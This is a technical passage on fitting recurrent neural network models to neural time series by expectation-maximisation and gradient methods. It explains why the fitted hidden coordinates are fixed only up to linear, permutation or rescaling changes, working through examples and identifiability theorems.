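The covariance of the states is H⁻¹, where H is the negative of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the log-probability, at the path that the search found. A sharper peak therefore means less uncertainty. In the example with readings of 1.0 and 0.6, the variances are 0.471 and 0.529.

The M-step also needs the average of φ(z), which differs from φ at the average state. For a Gaussian with mean m and variance σ²,

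⟨φ(z)⟩ = m P + σ² p

where P is the probability that z is positive and p is the density at zero. For z₂ this gives 0.56, compared with 0.435 if we simply applied the threshold to the most probable state. Similar formulas give the average products of states and above-threshold activity. Only the product of the activities of two different units has no exact formula in Durstewitz's derivation, and he approximates it.

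With these averages, the M-step is again a regression. Each unit has its own, because A is diagonal and W has zeros on its diagonal. For unit m, let βₜ contain the unit's own previous state and the previous above-threshold activity of the other units. Its entry in A and its row of W are then

(aₘ, wₘ) = (Σ ⟨(zₘ,ₜ − sₘ,ₜ) βₜᵀ⟩) (Σ ⟨βₜ βₜᵀ⟩)⁻¹

with sums from t = 2 to T. The observation parameters are

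B = (Σ xₜ ⟨φ(zₜ)⟩ᵀ) (Σ ⟨φ(zₜ) φ(zₜ)ᵀ⟩)⁻¹

R = diagonal part of Σ (xₜ xₜᵀ − B ⟨φ(zₜ)⟩ xₜᵀ) / T

The new μ is the estimated first state minus s₁, and Q stays at its preset value. The M-step therefore needs no gradient descent or learning rate.

The weak point is the single Gaussian, which leaves out the other pieces of the posterior and so can be badly wrong when a state is close to its threshold and the data are noisy. For the single unit with a reading of 1.0, the most probable state is 0.5, but the mean is only 0.12 because 42 per cent of the probability lies below threshold. Durstewitz's estimates agreed almost perfectly with those of the particle filter, but he compared them on an example with little noise.

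### Why the likelihood can fall

The Laplace approximation, like any approximate E-step, leaves a gap between the likelihood and its lower bound, so the likelihood can fall from one iteration to the next.

Thresholds make this worse. The M-step improves the parameters for the current combination of units above and below threshold. Under the new parameters, some states may end up on the other side. The next search then moves to a region with different matrices and may finish at a less probable path than before. Durstewitz saw small dips even in the best run on the memory network. There is no proof that his algorithm converges, and it continues through temporary falls until the changes become small or it reaches a maximum number of iterations.

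The result also depends on the starting point, as in the linear case, and the search for the path adds more local solutions. Durstewitz started EM from 240 random sets of parameters for the memory network and examined the five results with the highest likelihood. For the cortical recordings, he used between 36 and 400 starts, depending on the analysis. He suggests that one way to reduce computation is to fit a linear model first and start the PLRNN from its parameters, since the linear E-step requires solving the equations only once. He warns that this might bias the search.

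### Staged training

More random starts don't help if the likelihood itself favours the wrong kind of solution. EM can reach a high likelihood by adjusting the states to the measurements at every step while the transition rule remains poor. Koppe, Toutounji and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying nonlinear dynamical systems via generative recurrent neural networks*, designed a training schedule to prevent this. It shifts the weight from the measurements to the transition rule by lowering the process noise covariance Q in steps:

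1. Draw starting parameters for which the largest eigenvalue of A + W is below 1 in absolute value, which favours stable networks.
2. Set Q to the identity matrix and fit a linear model.
3. Keep Q the same and fit the PLRNN, starting from the linear estimate.
4. Fix B at its current value and refit the PLRNN with Q at 0.1, then 0.01, then 0.001 times the identity, each time starting from the previous estimate.
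5. Return Q to the identity and recompute the uncertainty of the states.

Between the third step and the end of the fourth, the penalty for departing from the transition rule becomes 1,000 times larger. Since B can no longer change, the network's own dynamics have to account for the data. Starting with the small Q would be harder, because EM moves slowly when Q is small, as in the linear case.

Koppe and colleagues compared this schedule with EM from random starts with Q fixed at 0.001. They used 100 noisy series from the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic system with three variables. The staged fits reproduced the system's long-run behaviour significantly better on average and reached higher likelihoods, although most still failed to reproduce the attractor. The likelihood was only moderately correlated with the quality of the reconstructed dynamics, which is a problem for the usual practice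 of running many starts and keeping the most likely result. Koppe and colleagues describe the schedule as an intuitive heuristic that still lacks a systematic derivation.

They also extended the algorithm to functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures a slow change in blood oxygen that follows neural activity. Each measurement depends on hidden states from several earlier steps, so the standard Kalman recursions do not apply directly, but the search over whole paths needs only extra terms in H.

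### Slow time scales

A network that has to hold information for a long time needs a direction in which its state hardly decays, and EM may not find one in a short recording. Schmidt, Koppe and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Multiple Time Scales and Long-Range Dependencies*, therefore added a penalty for some of the units:

τ Σᵢ [(Aᵢᵢ − 1)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Wᵢⱼ² + hᵢ²]

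Here τ sets the strength of the penalty, and h is a constant input to each unit, which later versions of the PLRNN use in place of thresholds. A unit with Aᵢᵢ = 1, no input from other units and hᵢ = 0 keeps its value indefinitely, apart from noise. A unit with parameters close to these loses its value slowly. The remaining units are not penalised and can still produce oscillations or chaos. Because the penalty is quadratic, the M-step still has a closed-form solution.

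Schmidt and colleagues tested this on a simulated neuron that fires bursts of fast spikes on top of a slow oscillation, using series of 1,500 time steps. A stronger penalty improved the reconstruction, almost entirely in the slow part of the signal. The penalised units mostly followed the slow oscillation and the others the spikes. An ordinary penalty that pulls all weights towards zero did not help, which makes sense because it also pulls Aᵢᵢ away from 1. On three memory benchmarks, performance was close to its best when 30 to 60 per cent of the units were penalised.

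As τ increased, more of the eigenvalues at the fixed points moved close to 1. An eigenvalue near 1 in a penalised fit is therefore weaker evidence of slow dynamics in the data than it would be in an unpenalised fit.

### EM and variational inference

Variational inference maximises the same lower bound L(q, θ) as EM, but it restricts q to a family of distributions and updates q and the parameters together by gradient ascent. *Reconstructing Nonlinear Dynamical Systems from Multi-Modal Time Series* (Kramer, Bommer and colleagues, 2022) compares EM with a version of variational inference in which neural networks map the observations to the mean and covariance of a Gaussian over the hidden path. The algorithm samples a path by adding scaled random noise to the mean. This makes the sample a differentiable function of the networks' outputs, so gradients can pass through it.

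Kramer and colleagues developed both methods for data that combine continuous measurements, such as brain activity, with categories, such as the stage of a task. With categorical data, the log-probability within a region is still concave but no longer quadratic, so one linear solution does not reach its peak. The EM version therefore uses Newton–Raphson steps, which repeatedly fit a quadratic and move towards the quadratic's peak. The same approach works for other common data types, such as counts. More complicated distributions may require a new derivation by hand for EM, whereas variational inference can usually handle them with few changes.

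The comparison favoured EM when data were scarce. On noisy Lorenz series of 1,000 time steps, EM gave better reconstructions on average, but its advantage disappeared when variational inference had 2,500 steps. On fMRI series of only 360 time points per person, only EM tended to succeed. This may be because variational inference has to train additional networks to infer the states, while the PLRNN algorithm calculates most of what it needs. Kramer and colleagues also point out that their EM algorithm uses second derivatives even where it has no closed form. For large problems, they consider variational inference the better choice. The evidence comes from one simulated system and one set of recordings, so the two methods may perform equally well at a different number of time steps on other data.

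### Variational sequential Monte Carlo

Particle methods return in a more efficient form in Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*. Their networks can have many units, but the weight matrix is a product UVᵀ, where U and V have one row per unit and only r columns. If the starting state and the noise also lie in the space spanned by the columns of U, the activity of all the units is U zₜ, and the r hidden variables follow

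zₜ = a zₜ₋₁ + Vᵀ φ(U zₜ₋₁) + εₜ

where a sets how much of the previous state remains and V absorbs the size of the time step. The particles then only have to cover r dimensions, however many units there are.

Instead of moving particles blindly with the transition rule, the method draws them from a proposal distribution that takes the current measurement into account. If the measurement is linear with Gaussian noise, the best proposal has a closed form. Its mean is

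F(zₜ₋₁) + K (xₜ − B F(zₜ₋₁))

where F(zₜ₋₁) is the predicted state and K is a Kalman gain that depends on the two noise covariances. If a single variable has equal process and observation noise, for example, the proposal lies halfway between the prediction and the measurement. Each particle then receives a weight that corrects for the difference between the proposal and the model, and resampling removes particles with low weights. For spike counts, where no such formula exists, a neural network learns to suggest states from recent observations.

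Multiplying the average weights from all steps gives an unbiased estimate of the likelihood. By Jensen's inequality, the expected logarithm of this estimate is a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The method increases this bound by backpropagating through the sampled paths, updating the network and the proposal together. It keeps EM's process noise, observation noise and lower bound, but replaces the closed-form M-step with many small gradient steps.

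The method's gradients are slightly biased because Pals and colleagues leave out the terms that come from resampling, which vary too much from run to run. In simulations with known networks, the method misestimated the process noise when it used too few particles or a proposal that ignored the current measurement. It recovered the correct noise level with enough particles and a proposal that took the measurement into account.

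Low rank also makes the fitted network easier to analyse. A threshold network with 100 units has up to 2^100 linear regions that could contain a fixed point. If its rank is 2, the state can reach at most 5,051 of them, because 100 lines divide a plane into at most that many regions. Pals and colleagues use this to find every fixed point by solving a manageable number of small linear systems.

### Generalised teacher forcing

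Gradient training has a particular difficulty with chaotic systems, in which small differences between states grow over time. If they grow by 10 per cent per step, a change in the state is about 14,000 times larger after 100 steps, and so is the gradient that training sends back through those steps. Hess and colleagues developed generalised teacher forcing to prevent this. As Pals and colleagues describe it, the method trains a deterministic network and pulls its state towards the data at every step:

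zₜ = (1 − α) F(zₜ₋₁) + α ẑₜ

Here ẑₜ is a state calculated from the measurement, and α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0 the network runs freely and the gradients can explode. With α = 1 each state comes straight from the data, so the network learns only to predict one step ahead. Values in between multiply the gradient by an extra factor of 1 − α at each step. If the gradient would otherwise grow by 10 per cent per step, α = 0.1 makes the total factor 0.99, and after 100 steps the gradient is about a third of its original size. The analyst can choose α from the system's largest Lyapunov exponent, which measures the average rate at which nearby paths separate. After training, the network runs without the correction.

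Pals and colleagues point out that the formula resembles a Kalman update. In their own method, the estimated noise covariances determine the balance between prediction and data, whereas teacher forcing sets α to keep the gradients under control. Generalised teacher forcing therefore uses data to correct the hidden state, as EM does, but it has no process noise, no distribution over paths and no likelihood bound. In the form that Hess and colleagues proposed, it also needs an observation map that can be inverted to obtain ẑₜ, which rules out spike counts, among other data. Fitting a network without process noise may also build random disturbances of the hidden state into the transition rule, a risk that Koppe and colleagues raise for deterministic models in general.

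### Choosing between EM and gradient methods

The evidence favours EM over gradient descent for a short recording and a PLRNN with perhaps 5 to 20 hidden units. In addition to the comparison by Kramer and colleagues, Durstewitz reports a preliminary test of EM against Adagrad, an early form of adaptive gradient descent, on the memory network. The best EM estimates of A and W had correlations above 0.78 with the true values, compared with below 0.51 for the best Adagrad estimates. This result is weak evidence about later gradient methods, which use the data to correct the states during training.

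Gradient methods are better suited to long recordings, large networks and unusual types of data, because they don't require a closed-form M-step for each new model. If the process noise is of interest, variational sequential Monte Carlo is more suitable than teacher forcing. Gradient methods and EM can also complement each other. Schmidt and colleagues trained the same kind of network by gradient descent on memory tasks with known target outputs, and by EM to reconstruct an unknown system from a short time series.

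In 2026 researchers still use EM for models with an exact or nearly exact E-step. Sunil and Balasingam use it with linear models for time series classification, and *EM-KalmanNet* develops a variant for tracking.

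## Why hidden coordinates are fixed only up to a linear change

EM returns one set of parameters and one path of hidden states, but the data do not determine which axes to use for the state. A linear model fits the data equally well after any invertible change of axes. Nonlinear units rule out many of these changes, and the activation function determines which ones remain.

### One system in three sets of coordinates

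The linear-Gaussian model has the equations zₜ = A zₜ₋₁ + εₜ and xₜ = B zₜ + ηₜ, with noise covariances Q and R. Now describe the state by z′ₜ = V zₜ, where V is any invertible matrix. Multiplying the first equation by V and writing V⁻¹z′ for z in both equations gives

z′ₜ = VAV⁻¹ z′ₜ₋₁ + Vεₜ

xₜ = BV⁻¹ z′ₜ + ηₜ

This is again a linear-Gaussian model, with parameters

A′ = VAV⁻¹, B′ = BV⁻¹, Q′ = VQVᵀ

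The mean of the first state changes in the same way as z, and its covariance in the same way as Q. Any input weights C become VC, and R stays the same. Each measurement xₜ is unchanged, so both models give every possible dataset the same likelihood. Sattar and colleagues call V a similarity transform and treat the two descriptions as equally valid. *Probing the relationship between linear dynamical systems and low-rank recurrent neural network models* (Valente, Ostojic and Pillow, 2021) makes the same point about linear models of neural populations. If both equations also contain constant terms, the states can also shift by a constant, which makes the ambiguity affine.

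For example, suppose that two units do not interact. The first keeps 0.9 of its state at each step, the second keeps 0.5, and the observer measures their sum. Then A = diag(0.9, 0.5) and B = [1 1]. Let V have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so that the new first variable is the sum of the old two and the second is unchanged. The new transition matrix has rows (0.9, −0.4) and (0, 0.5), and B′ = [1 0]. In the new coordinates, the second variable inhibits the first and the observer measures only the first, even though the original units did not interact and both contributed to the measurement.

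Without noise, the original system goes from (1, 2) to (0.9, 1.0) and then to (0.81, 0.5), so the measurements are 3, 1.9 and 1.31. The new system goes from (3, 2) to (1.9, 1.0) and then to (1.31, 0.5), and its first unit alone produces the same three measurements.

If the process noise covariance Q was the identity, this V changes it to a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). An analyst might rule out such correlated noise by requiring Q to be the identity, but the axes can still rotate. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives a transition matrix with rows (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7), in which the units excite each other. Rotating them 45 degrees the other way instead changes 0.2 to −0.2, so the units inhibit each other.

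The table compares the three versions, assuming that one cue puts the original network in state (1, 0) and another puts it in state (0, 1).

| | Original | After V | After a 45-degree turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows of A | (0.9, 0), (0, 0.5) | (0.9, −0.4), (0, 0.5) | (0.7, 0.2), (0.2, 0.7) |
| B | [1 1] | [1 0] | [0 1.41] |
| Rows of Q | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (2, 1), (1, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) |
| Eigenvalues of A | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.5 |
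| Unit 1 after cue 1 and cue 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| Angle between the two cue states | 90° | 45° | 90° |

If EM starts from linearly transformed parameters, every smoothed state and every update is transformed in the same way, and the likelihood at each iteration is unchanged. The starting guess therefore determines the coordinates of the final estimate. Two runs that reach the same maximum can return very different weights, so averaging those weights would make no sense.

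### What survives a change of coordinates

A and VAV⁻¹ have the same eigenvalues, because VAV⁻¹ − λI equals V(A − λI)V⁻¹, which is singular for the same values of λ as A − λI. So in all three versions of the example, part of a disturbance halves at every step, and the rest takes between six and seven steps to halve.

The hidden coordinates of a nonlinear network can also be changed linearly, by setting z′ = Vz for an invertible matrix V. The transition rule then becomes F′(z′) = V F(V⁻¹z′). If z* is a fixed point of F, then Vz* is a fixed point of F′, and the Jacobian there is VJV⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues as J. The number of fixed points, their stability and the network's outputs at them therefore stay the same. Such a change cannot turn a memory with two stable states into one with a single decaying state. A ring of states may become an ellipse but remains a closed loop.

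A linear change of the hidden coordinates also leaves the model's predictions unchanged, including forecasts of future measurements from past ones. Accuracy on held-out data therefore cannot show which coordinates are the true ones.

A linear change of coordinates does not preserve the weights between individual units or the zeros in the weight matrix. It also does not preserve a unit's tuning, which is the pattern of conditions to which the unit responds. In the example, unit 1 originally responds only to cue 1, but after the change V it responds equally to both cues.

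Rotations preserve angles and distances between states, but other linear changes do not. Claims that a network amplifies its inputs therefore depend on the choice of coordinates. In the original coordinates, every disturbance shrinks by at least 10 per cent per step. After the change of coordinates V, some disturbances grow by about 1 per cent in their first step, because V changes how their size is measured.

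In a fitted linear model, whether one hidden unit inhibits another depends on the choice of axes, but the decay rate of the slowest part of the state does not. An analyst who finds that this part decays by 10 per cent per step can therefore report the rate as a property of the system, subject to estimation error.

### Conventions for the process noise

Analysts often fix Q to remove some of the freedom. If Q has no zero-noise direction, choosing V = Q^(−1/2) turns it into the identity. Then only rotations and reflections, the matrices with VVᵀ = I, leave Q unchanged. With five hidden variables, this reduces the number of free values in V from 25 to 10.

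Requiring only that Q be diagonal removes less freedom, because the axes can still be scaled separately as well as rotated. With five hidden variables, 15 values remain free.

If A has real, distinct eigenvalues, we can also make it diagonal, which leaves only the order and scale of the hidden variables undetermined. Every such linear network, however densely connected, is equivalent to one in which no unit influences any other, although the noise in different units may then be correlated. A linear fit alone therefore cannot show that hidden units interact.

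Noise can also add an ambiguity that no V accounts for. In the example, suppose that Q has rows (0.905, 0.275) and (0.275, 0.625) instead of being the identity, while A, B and R stay the same. In the steady state, the variance of the measurements and their covariances at every time lag do not change, because less noise in each unit compensates for the new correlation between the units' noise. Since the measurements are Gaussian, the two models are indistinguishable. No V turns one into the other, because V would have to leave both A and B unchanged, and here only the identity does.

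The problem arises because we cannot separate the covariance of the two units from their variances using one output. In this example, two linearly independent measurements at each step would solve it. Fixing Q to the identity would not, because the difference would then appear in A, which would have the same eigenvalues but different weights. So even where the data determine A and B up to a linear change, they may not determine the noise, and smoothed states that depend on the noise may also differ.

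### How the activation function restricts the freedom

Changing coordinates from z to z′ = Vz turns a network's recurrent term Wφ(z) into VWφ(V⁻¹z′). This can be written in the original form, with new weights VWV⁻¹, if applying V⁻¹ before the activation function φ has the same effect as applying it afterwards. For most matrices it does not, so the transformed system produces the same outputs but is no longer a network of the same kind. An analyst who assumes that kind of network therefore rules out the transformed system.

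Albertini and Sontag, in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, work out which matrices pass this test. Take one row t of such a matrix. For all values of the inputs, it must satisfy

φ(t₁z₁ + t₂z₂ + …) = t₁φ(z₁) + t₂φ(z₂) + …

Suppose t₁ and t₂ are both non-zero. Differentiating with respect to z₁ shows that the slope of φ at the weighted sum equals its slope at z₁, and differentiating with respect to z₂ shows that it also equals the slope at z₂. The slope would then be the same everywhere, and φ would be linear. So if φ is differentiable and nonlinear, each row of the matrix has a single non-zero entry. The matrix can reorder the units and multiply each by a number λ for which φ(λz) = λφ(z), but it cannot mix them.

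In a tanh network, the only numbers that can multiply a unit's state without changing the network's behavior are 1 and −1. Multiplying by −1 works if all the unit's incoming and outgoing weights change sign too. Counting these sign changes and the ways to reorder the units, a network of five units has 2⁵ × 5! = 3,840 equivalent versions, compared with a continuous infinity in the linear case.

The threshold-linear function is not differentiable at its threshold, but a direct check also shows that units cannot mix. Here λ can be any positive number, since max(0, λz) = λ max(0, z). It cannot be negative, because that would swap the active and silent sides of the threshold. Reordering and positive rescaling turn W into VWV⁻¹, where each weight Wᵢⱼ becomes dᵢWᵢⱼ/dⱼ for positive scales d. This can change a weight's size but not its sign, and it cannot create a missing connection. The product of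 the weights around any closed loop also stays the same, because the scales cancel.

Low-rank networks allow much more freedom in their hidden variables. If we write the low-rank weight matrix as MNᵀ, to keep V for the change of coordinates, the hidden variables in the model of Pals and colleagues follow

zₜ = a zₜ₋₁ + Nᵀφ(M zₜ₋₁) + εₜ

Setting z′ = Vz gives

z′ₜ = a z′ₜ₋₁ + VNᵀφ(MV⁻¹ z′ₜ₋₁) + Vεₜ

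Replacing the hidden variables z with Vz leaves the form of the model unchanged for every invertible V, with MV⁻¹ in place of M and VNᵀ in place of Nᵀ. The activation function does not restrict V because it acts on the many units Mz, whose activity stays the same. The self-term does not restrict V either, because its coefficient a is the same for all the hidden variables.

The product of the two new matrices is MV⁻¹VNᵀ = MNᵀ, so the weights between the units also stay the same. In a low-rank network, an analyst should therefore not interpret the axes of z, but might still interpret the full weight matrix, provided the link between units and recorded neurons is known. If the outputs depend only on z, threshold-linear units can still be reordered and rescaled without changing the outputs.

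Valente and colleagues choose one factorisation with a singular value decomposition, which gives M perpendicular columns of length one. This makes fits easier to compare, but gives no reason to think the brain uses the resulting axes. They also show that a linear low-rank network may need up to twice as many hidden variables as its rank when noise enters every unit. Pals and colleagues avoid needing the extra variables by assuming that the noise lies in the space spanned by the columns of M.

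| Network | Changes that keep its form | What stays the same in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Any invertible V | Eigenvalues |
| Low-rank, hidden variables only | Any invertible V | The full matrix MNᵀ |
| tanh units | Reordering and sign flips | Absolute values, products around loops |
| Threshold-linear units | Reordering and positive rescaling | Signs, zeros, products around loops |

*Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Albertini and Dai Pra, also studies networks with both linear and nonlinear units. These networks have infinitely many equivalent versions, but far fewer than a purely linear system, because the linear units can mix only with each other.

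A threshold-linear unit behaves like a linear one if it stays above its threshold throughout a recording. Several such units can be replaced by linear mixtures of one another without visibly changing the data. Gaussian noise would eventually push them below threshold, so an infinitely long recording could be enough to distinguish the mixtures from the original units, but a real one may not be.

### The scale of the states in a PLRNN

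Durstewitz points out that the cues to units 1 and 2 of the five-unit memory network partly fix the order of the units. Only the other three units can exchange labels, so six orders are possible. The cues also enter with a fixed weight of 1, which sets the scale of units 1 and 2 but leaves the scale of each other unit free.

Fixing Q removes the free scales but does not recover the true ones. Suppose two units without external input have process noise variances of 0.04 and 0.01, and the analyst sets both to 0.01. Halving the state of the first unit in the fitted model can compensate exactly for this change. If the true weights between the two units are both 0.6, the weight from the second to the first becomes 0.3 and the weight in the other direction becomes 1.2. The two equal connections now appear to differ by a factor of four, although their product is still 0.36.

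Fixing Q sets the scale of each state by the size of its own process noise. The sizes of weights in different parts of the network are then comparable only if the true noise levels are equal. A unit that receives a cue with a fixed weight cannot be rescaled to match the chosen Q, so a wrong noise value for that unit is an error in the model.

This also explains why Koppe and colleagues fix B before they lower Q in their staged training. If B could change, the network could shrink its states and enlarge B to compensate, and the smaller Q would not constrain the transition rule any further.

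Durstewitz mentions a second kind of compensation, in which some of the variance due to process noise is counted as observation noise. In a linear model with one hidden variable, this compensation is exact only if the state doesn't depend on its past values. Otherwise, the covariances over time distinguish the two kinds of noise, although the difference may be too small to detect in a short recording.

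Durstewitz also expects, by analogy with the linear case, that a PLRNN is identifiable only up to some class of piecewise-linear transformations, but he does not derive this class. This is plausible because the measurements contain only the above-threshold part of each state. For instance, we could halve a unit's state whenever it is negative and leave it unchanged when it is positive, and the outputs would stay the same.

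However, the transformed system would not be a PLRNN. A unit that kept a fraction a of its state would have to multiply its state by 2a when it rose from below its threshold to above it, and by a when it stayed below. Noise around the threshold would have half its spread on one side and its full spread on the other, so it would no longer be Gaussian.

The noise argument also applies to any continuous, invertible, piecewise-linear change of states that turns Gaussian noise with constant covariance into Gaussian noise that also has constant covariance. The matrices on the two sides of a boundary between linear pieces must either be equal or differ by a reflection. A reflection would fold one side onto the other and make the change non-invertible, so the matrices must be equal everywhere and the change must be affine. If the change must also preserve the thresholds, it can only reorder the coordinates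 and rescale them by positive factors.

This suggests that Durstewitz's class is smaller than he expected, but it does not prove that a PLRNN is identifiable. Two models might produce the same observations without a one-to-one relation between their states, as with the two noise covariances above. Tolle and colleagues prove affine identifiability, including for nonlinear observation maps, but they make additional assumptions.

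Durstewitz considers the ambiguity less serious for studying the dynamics than for recovering exact parameters. This is right for reordering and rescaling, which preserve the fixed points and eigenvalues.

### When inputs and outputs determine the weights

An experimenter who controls the inputs can learn much more from the responses. Consider a single unit without recurrence that turns an input s into an output b tanh(cs), where c is the input weight and b is the output weight. If the unit were linear, only the product bc would matter, so c = 1 and b = 2 would give the same output as c = 2 and b = 1. With tanh, an input of 1 produces 1.52 with the first pair of weights and 0.96 with the second. Albertini and Sontag explain this by taking derivatives at zero, which show that two such units with the same response must have the same bc and the same bc³. The units therefore have the same c²,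 and their weights can differ only in sign.

Albertini and Sontag, in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, prove a result of this kind for networks of the form

zₜ = A zₜ₋₁ + σ(W zₜ₋₁ + C sₜ)

xₜ = B zₜ

where σ acts on each unit separately. Their conditions are:

- The network starts at z = 0 and has no noise.
- Every unit has the same known activation function σ. It is odd and infinitely differentiable, with a non-zero slope and infinitely many non-zero derivatives at zero. Its slope approaches zero for very large positive and negative inputs.
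- A is diagonal.
- Every row of C contains a non-zero weight, and no two rows are equal or opposite.
- Every column of B contains a non-zero weight.
- The pair (A + W, C) is controllable. For n units, this means that the columns of C, (A + W)C, …, (A + W)ⁿ⁻¹C together span all n dimensions.

If two networks meet these conditions and give the same outputs for every input sequence, they have the same number of units and the same weights, apart from reordering and sign flips.

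The proof recovers the matrices in stages. From rest, the first output is Bσ(Cs₁). Because no two rows of C are equal or opposite, the units' responses are linearly independent functions of s₁, so this output determines B and C up to the order and signs of the units. A very large second input then drives every unit to where its slope is nearly zero. Any remaining effect of s₁ on the second output must have passed through A, so that effect determines A. Controllability ensures that the inputs excite enough directions to determine W.

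Albertini and Sontag obtained similar results in continuous time, where the activation function σ need not be odd. If it is not odd, sign flips are ruled out and only the order of the units remains undetermined. If σ is analytic with a bounded derivative, one input signal is enough in theory to identify the network, and almost any smooth signal works.

In *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, Albertini and Sontag extend the result to networks that start from an unknown state and have no separate term A zₜ₋₁. They keep the condition on C but replace controllability and the condition on B with observability. A network is observable if any two different starting states give different outputs for at least one input sequence. The activation function must be odd, and its scaled and shifted copies, except those that are equal or opposite, must be linearly independent of each other and of a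 constant. Albertini and Dai Pra show that tanh and arctan meet this requirement and that no polynomial does.

Recovery can fail when the activation function is cubic. Albertini and Dai Pra describe two units with σ(z) = z³, W = diag(4, 1), input weights 1 and 2, and B = [−8 1]. From rest, an input s takes the units to s³ and 8s³, so the output is −8s³ + 8s³ = 0. The second state stays at eight times the first on every later step, so the output is always zero even though both units respond to every input.

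These theorems apply to few of the networks that researchers fit with EM. In the memory network, units 3, 4 and 5 receive no cue, so three rows of C are zero. The threshold-linear function is neither odd nor smooth, and it leaves the scale free, which the theorems exclude. In brain recordings the inputs are usually unknown. The conditions are sufficient, so a network that fails some of them may still be identifiable, but showing this would need a separate argument.

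Albertini and Sontag also leave open the effects of noise and the amount of data needed. Weak inputs are likely to be particularly difficult, because tanh is almost linear near zero. With an input of 0.1, the two single units above give outputs of 0.199 and 0.197. Measurement noise could easily hide this difference, leaving the hidden coordinates fixed, in practice, only up to a linear change.

### Directions that never reach the output

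Some parts of the hidden state have no effect on any measurement. In a linear system, a direction d is unobservable if BAᵏd = 0 for every k ≥ 0. Adding any multiple of d to the starting state then leaves all outputs unchanged. This can happen even if every unit is connected to the output. Suppose two units each keep their whole state, so A is the identity, and the observer measures their sum. The starting states (0, 0) and (0.5, −0.5) both sum to zero, so the observer can never tell them apart.

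With nonlinear units, the two starting states can produce different outputs. Suppose the units have input weights of 1 and 2, and each applies tanh to the sum of its previous state and its weighted input. An input of 1 then produces an output of tanh(1) + tanh(2) = 1.73 from the first starting state and tanh(1.5) + tanh(1.5) = 1.81 from the second. In the linear system, both outputs would be 3.

Albertini and Sontag (1992), in *State Observability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove that a network of the form σ(Wz + Cs), with a suitable activation function and the same condition on C, is observable exactly when it meets two requirements. First, no non-zero state may satisfy both Wz = 0 and Bz = 0, because such a state would affect neither the next step nor the current output. Second, every unit must have a path to the output through non-zero weights. An analyst can check this by marking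 the units connected directly to the output, then repeatedly marking any unit that connects to a marked one until no more can be added.

Any unit that remains unmarked can receive signals from the rest of the network but never sends any back to the units that affect the output. Albertini and Sontag show that removing these unmarked units leaves the outputs unchanged, so we cannot tell from the outputs whether such units exist.

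Observability is also necessary for identifying a network together with its starting state. In one example from Albertini and Dai Pra, two units have no recurrent weights and a single output depends on both. The starting state affects only the first measurement, and that one number can't determine two unknown values. The starting state is therefore ambiguous, even though the network can't be made smaller without changing its outputs.

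If a PLRNN unit's entry in A is zero, its exact value has no effect while the unit is below its threshold, even on the unit's own later states.

EM returns estimates even for parameters that the data do not constrain. If a fitted unit has no path to the output, its distribution given the data is the one that its current parameters predict from the other units. An exact M-step therefore leaves the unit's incoming weights, self-weight and noise level unchanged. However many iterations the analyst runs, these parameters keep the values they had when the unit lost its path to the output, which may be their random starting values.

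## Assumptions and interventions that narrow the ambiguity

So far the observation map G has been linear, or a threshold followed by a linear map. If G can be any nonlinear function, we know much less about the hidden states, because an analyst can apply a nonlinear change of variables to them and let G reverse it. Suppose a single hidden variable z halves at every step, going from 2 to 1 to 0.5. The new variable z′ = z + z³ then goes from 10 to 2 to 0.625. It loses 80 per cent of its value in the first step and 69 per cent in the second, so it follows a nonlinear rule, whereas z follows a linear one. An observation map that first converts z′ back to z gives the same measurements.

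In a system without noise, a smooth warp with a smooth inverse preserves the number of fixed points and their eigenvalues. It does not preserve distances, straight lines or the rate at which distant states return to a fixed point.

### What Gaussian process noise rules out

Process noise makes such warps detectable. If z has process noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, z′ has about the same noise near z = 0. But near z = 2, z′ changes 13 times as fast as z, so its noise has a standard deviation of about 1.3. A model whose noise has the same covariance everywhere cannot describe z′.

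Tolle and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Their conditions are:

- G is injective, meaning that different states give different noiseless measurements. G, its inverse and the transition rule F are continuously differentiable.
- The process noise is Gaussian, has a constant covariance Q and affects every direction of the state space.
- The Jacobian of F is invertible for at least one state.
- The distribution of the measurements given the noiseless signal is known, and it preserves enough information to recover the distribution of that signal. Additive Gaussian noise and Poisson spike counts both meet this condition.

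If two models meet these conditions and give the observations the same distribution, their hidden states differ only by an invertible affine map, z′ = Vz + c.

The proof first removes the observation noise. Since G is injective, each noiseless signal then corresponds to one state in each model, so some function h converts the states of the first model into those of the second. With one hidden variable and noise variances q and q′, the two models must agree on how probable z_t is after any previous state. Compare two previous states u and v that lead to different predictions. Subtracting their log-probabilities removes every term that depends on z_t alone, including the correction for stretching the axis, and leaves

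z_t (F(u) − F(v)) / q = h(z_t) (F′(h(u)) − F′(h(v))) / q′ + constant

The left side is affine in z_t, so h must be affine too. With several hidden variables, the predictions must differ in every direction, which the invertible Jacobian guarantees. Tolle and colleagues use derivatives instead of differences, but the same terms cancel.

The argument works only if the state depends on its past. If two hidden variables were pure Gaussian noise with equal variances, we could rotate each state around the mean by an angle that depends on its distance from the mean. This would twist the state space into a spiral without changing the distribution.

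Even when the state depends on its past, any invertible linear change of the whole space, including a rotation, remains possible because the noise stays Gaussian with a constant covariance. Under the theorem, the state is therefore determined up to an invertible linear change and a shift, even when the observation map is nonlinear and unknown.

### Thresholded outputs and the PLRNN

The theorem does not cover Durstewitz's PLRNN, whose measurements depend only on above-threshold activity. With a threshold of zero, states of −1 and −2 give the same noiseless measurement, so the function h in the proof need not exist. An observer who sees only two outputs of the five-unit memory network has the same problem, since no continuous map from five dimensions to two is injective. The kink in the transition rule also violates the smoothness condition, but this matters less because the subtraction above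 does not use the slope of F.

A PLRNN with a linear readout is easier to identify if it has at least as many independent measurements as units. If the observation noise is also known, the states of two equivalent models are linearly related. If every unit also influences at least one other, the thresholds restrict this relation to reordering and positive rescaling.

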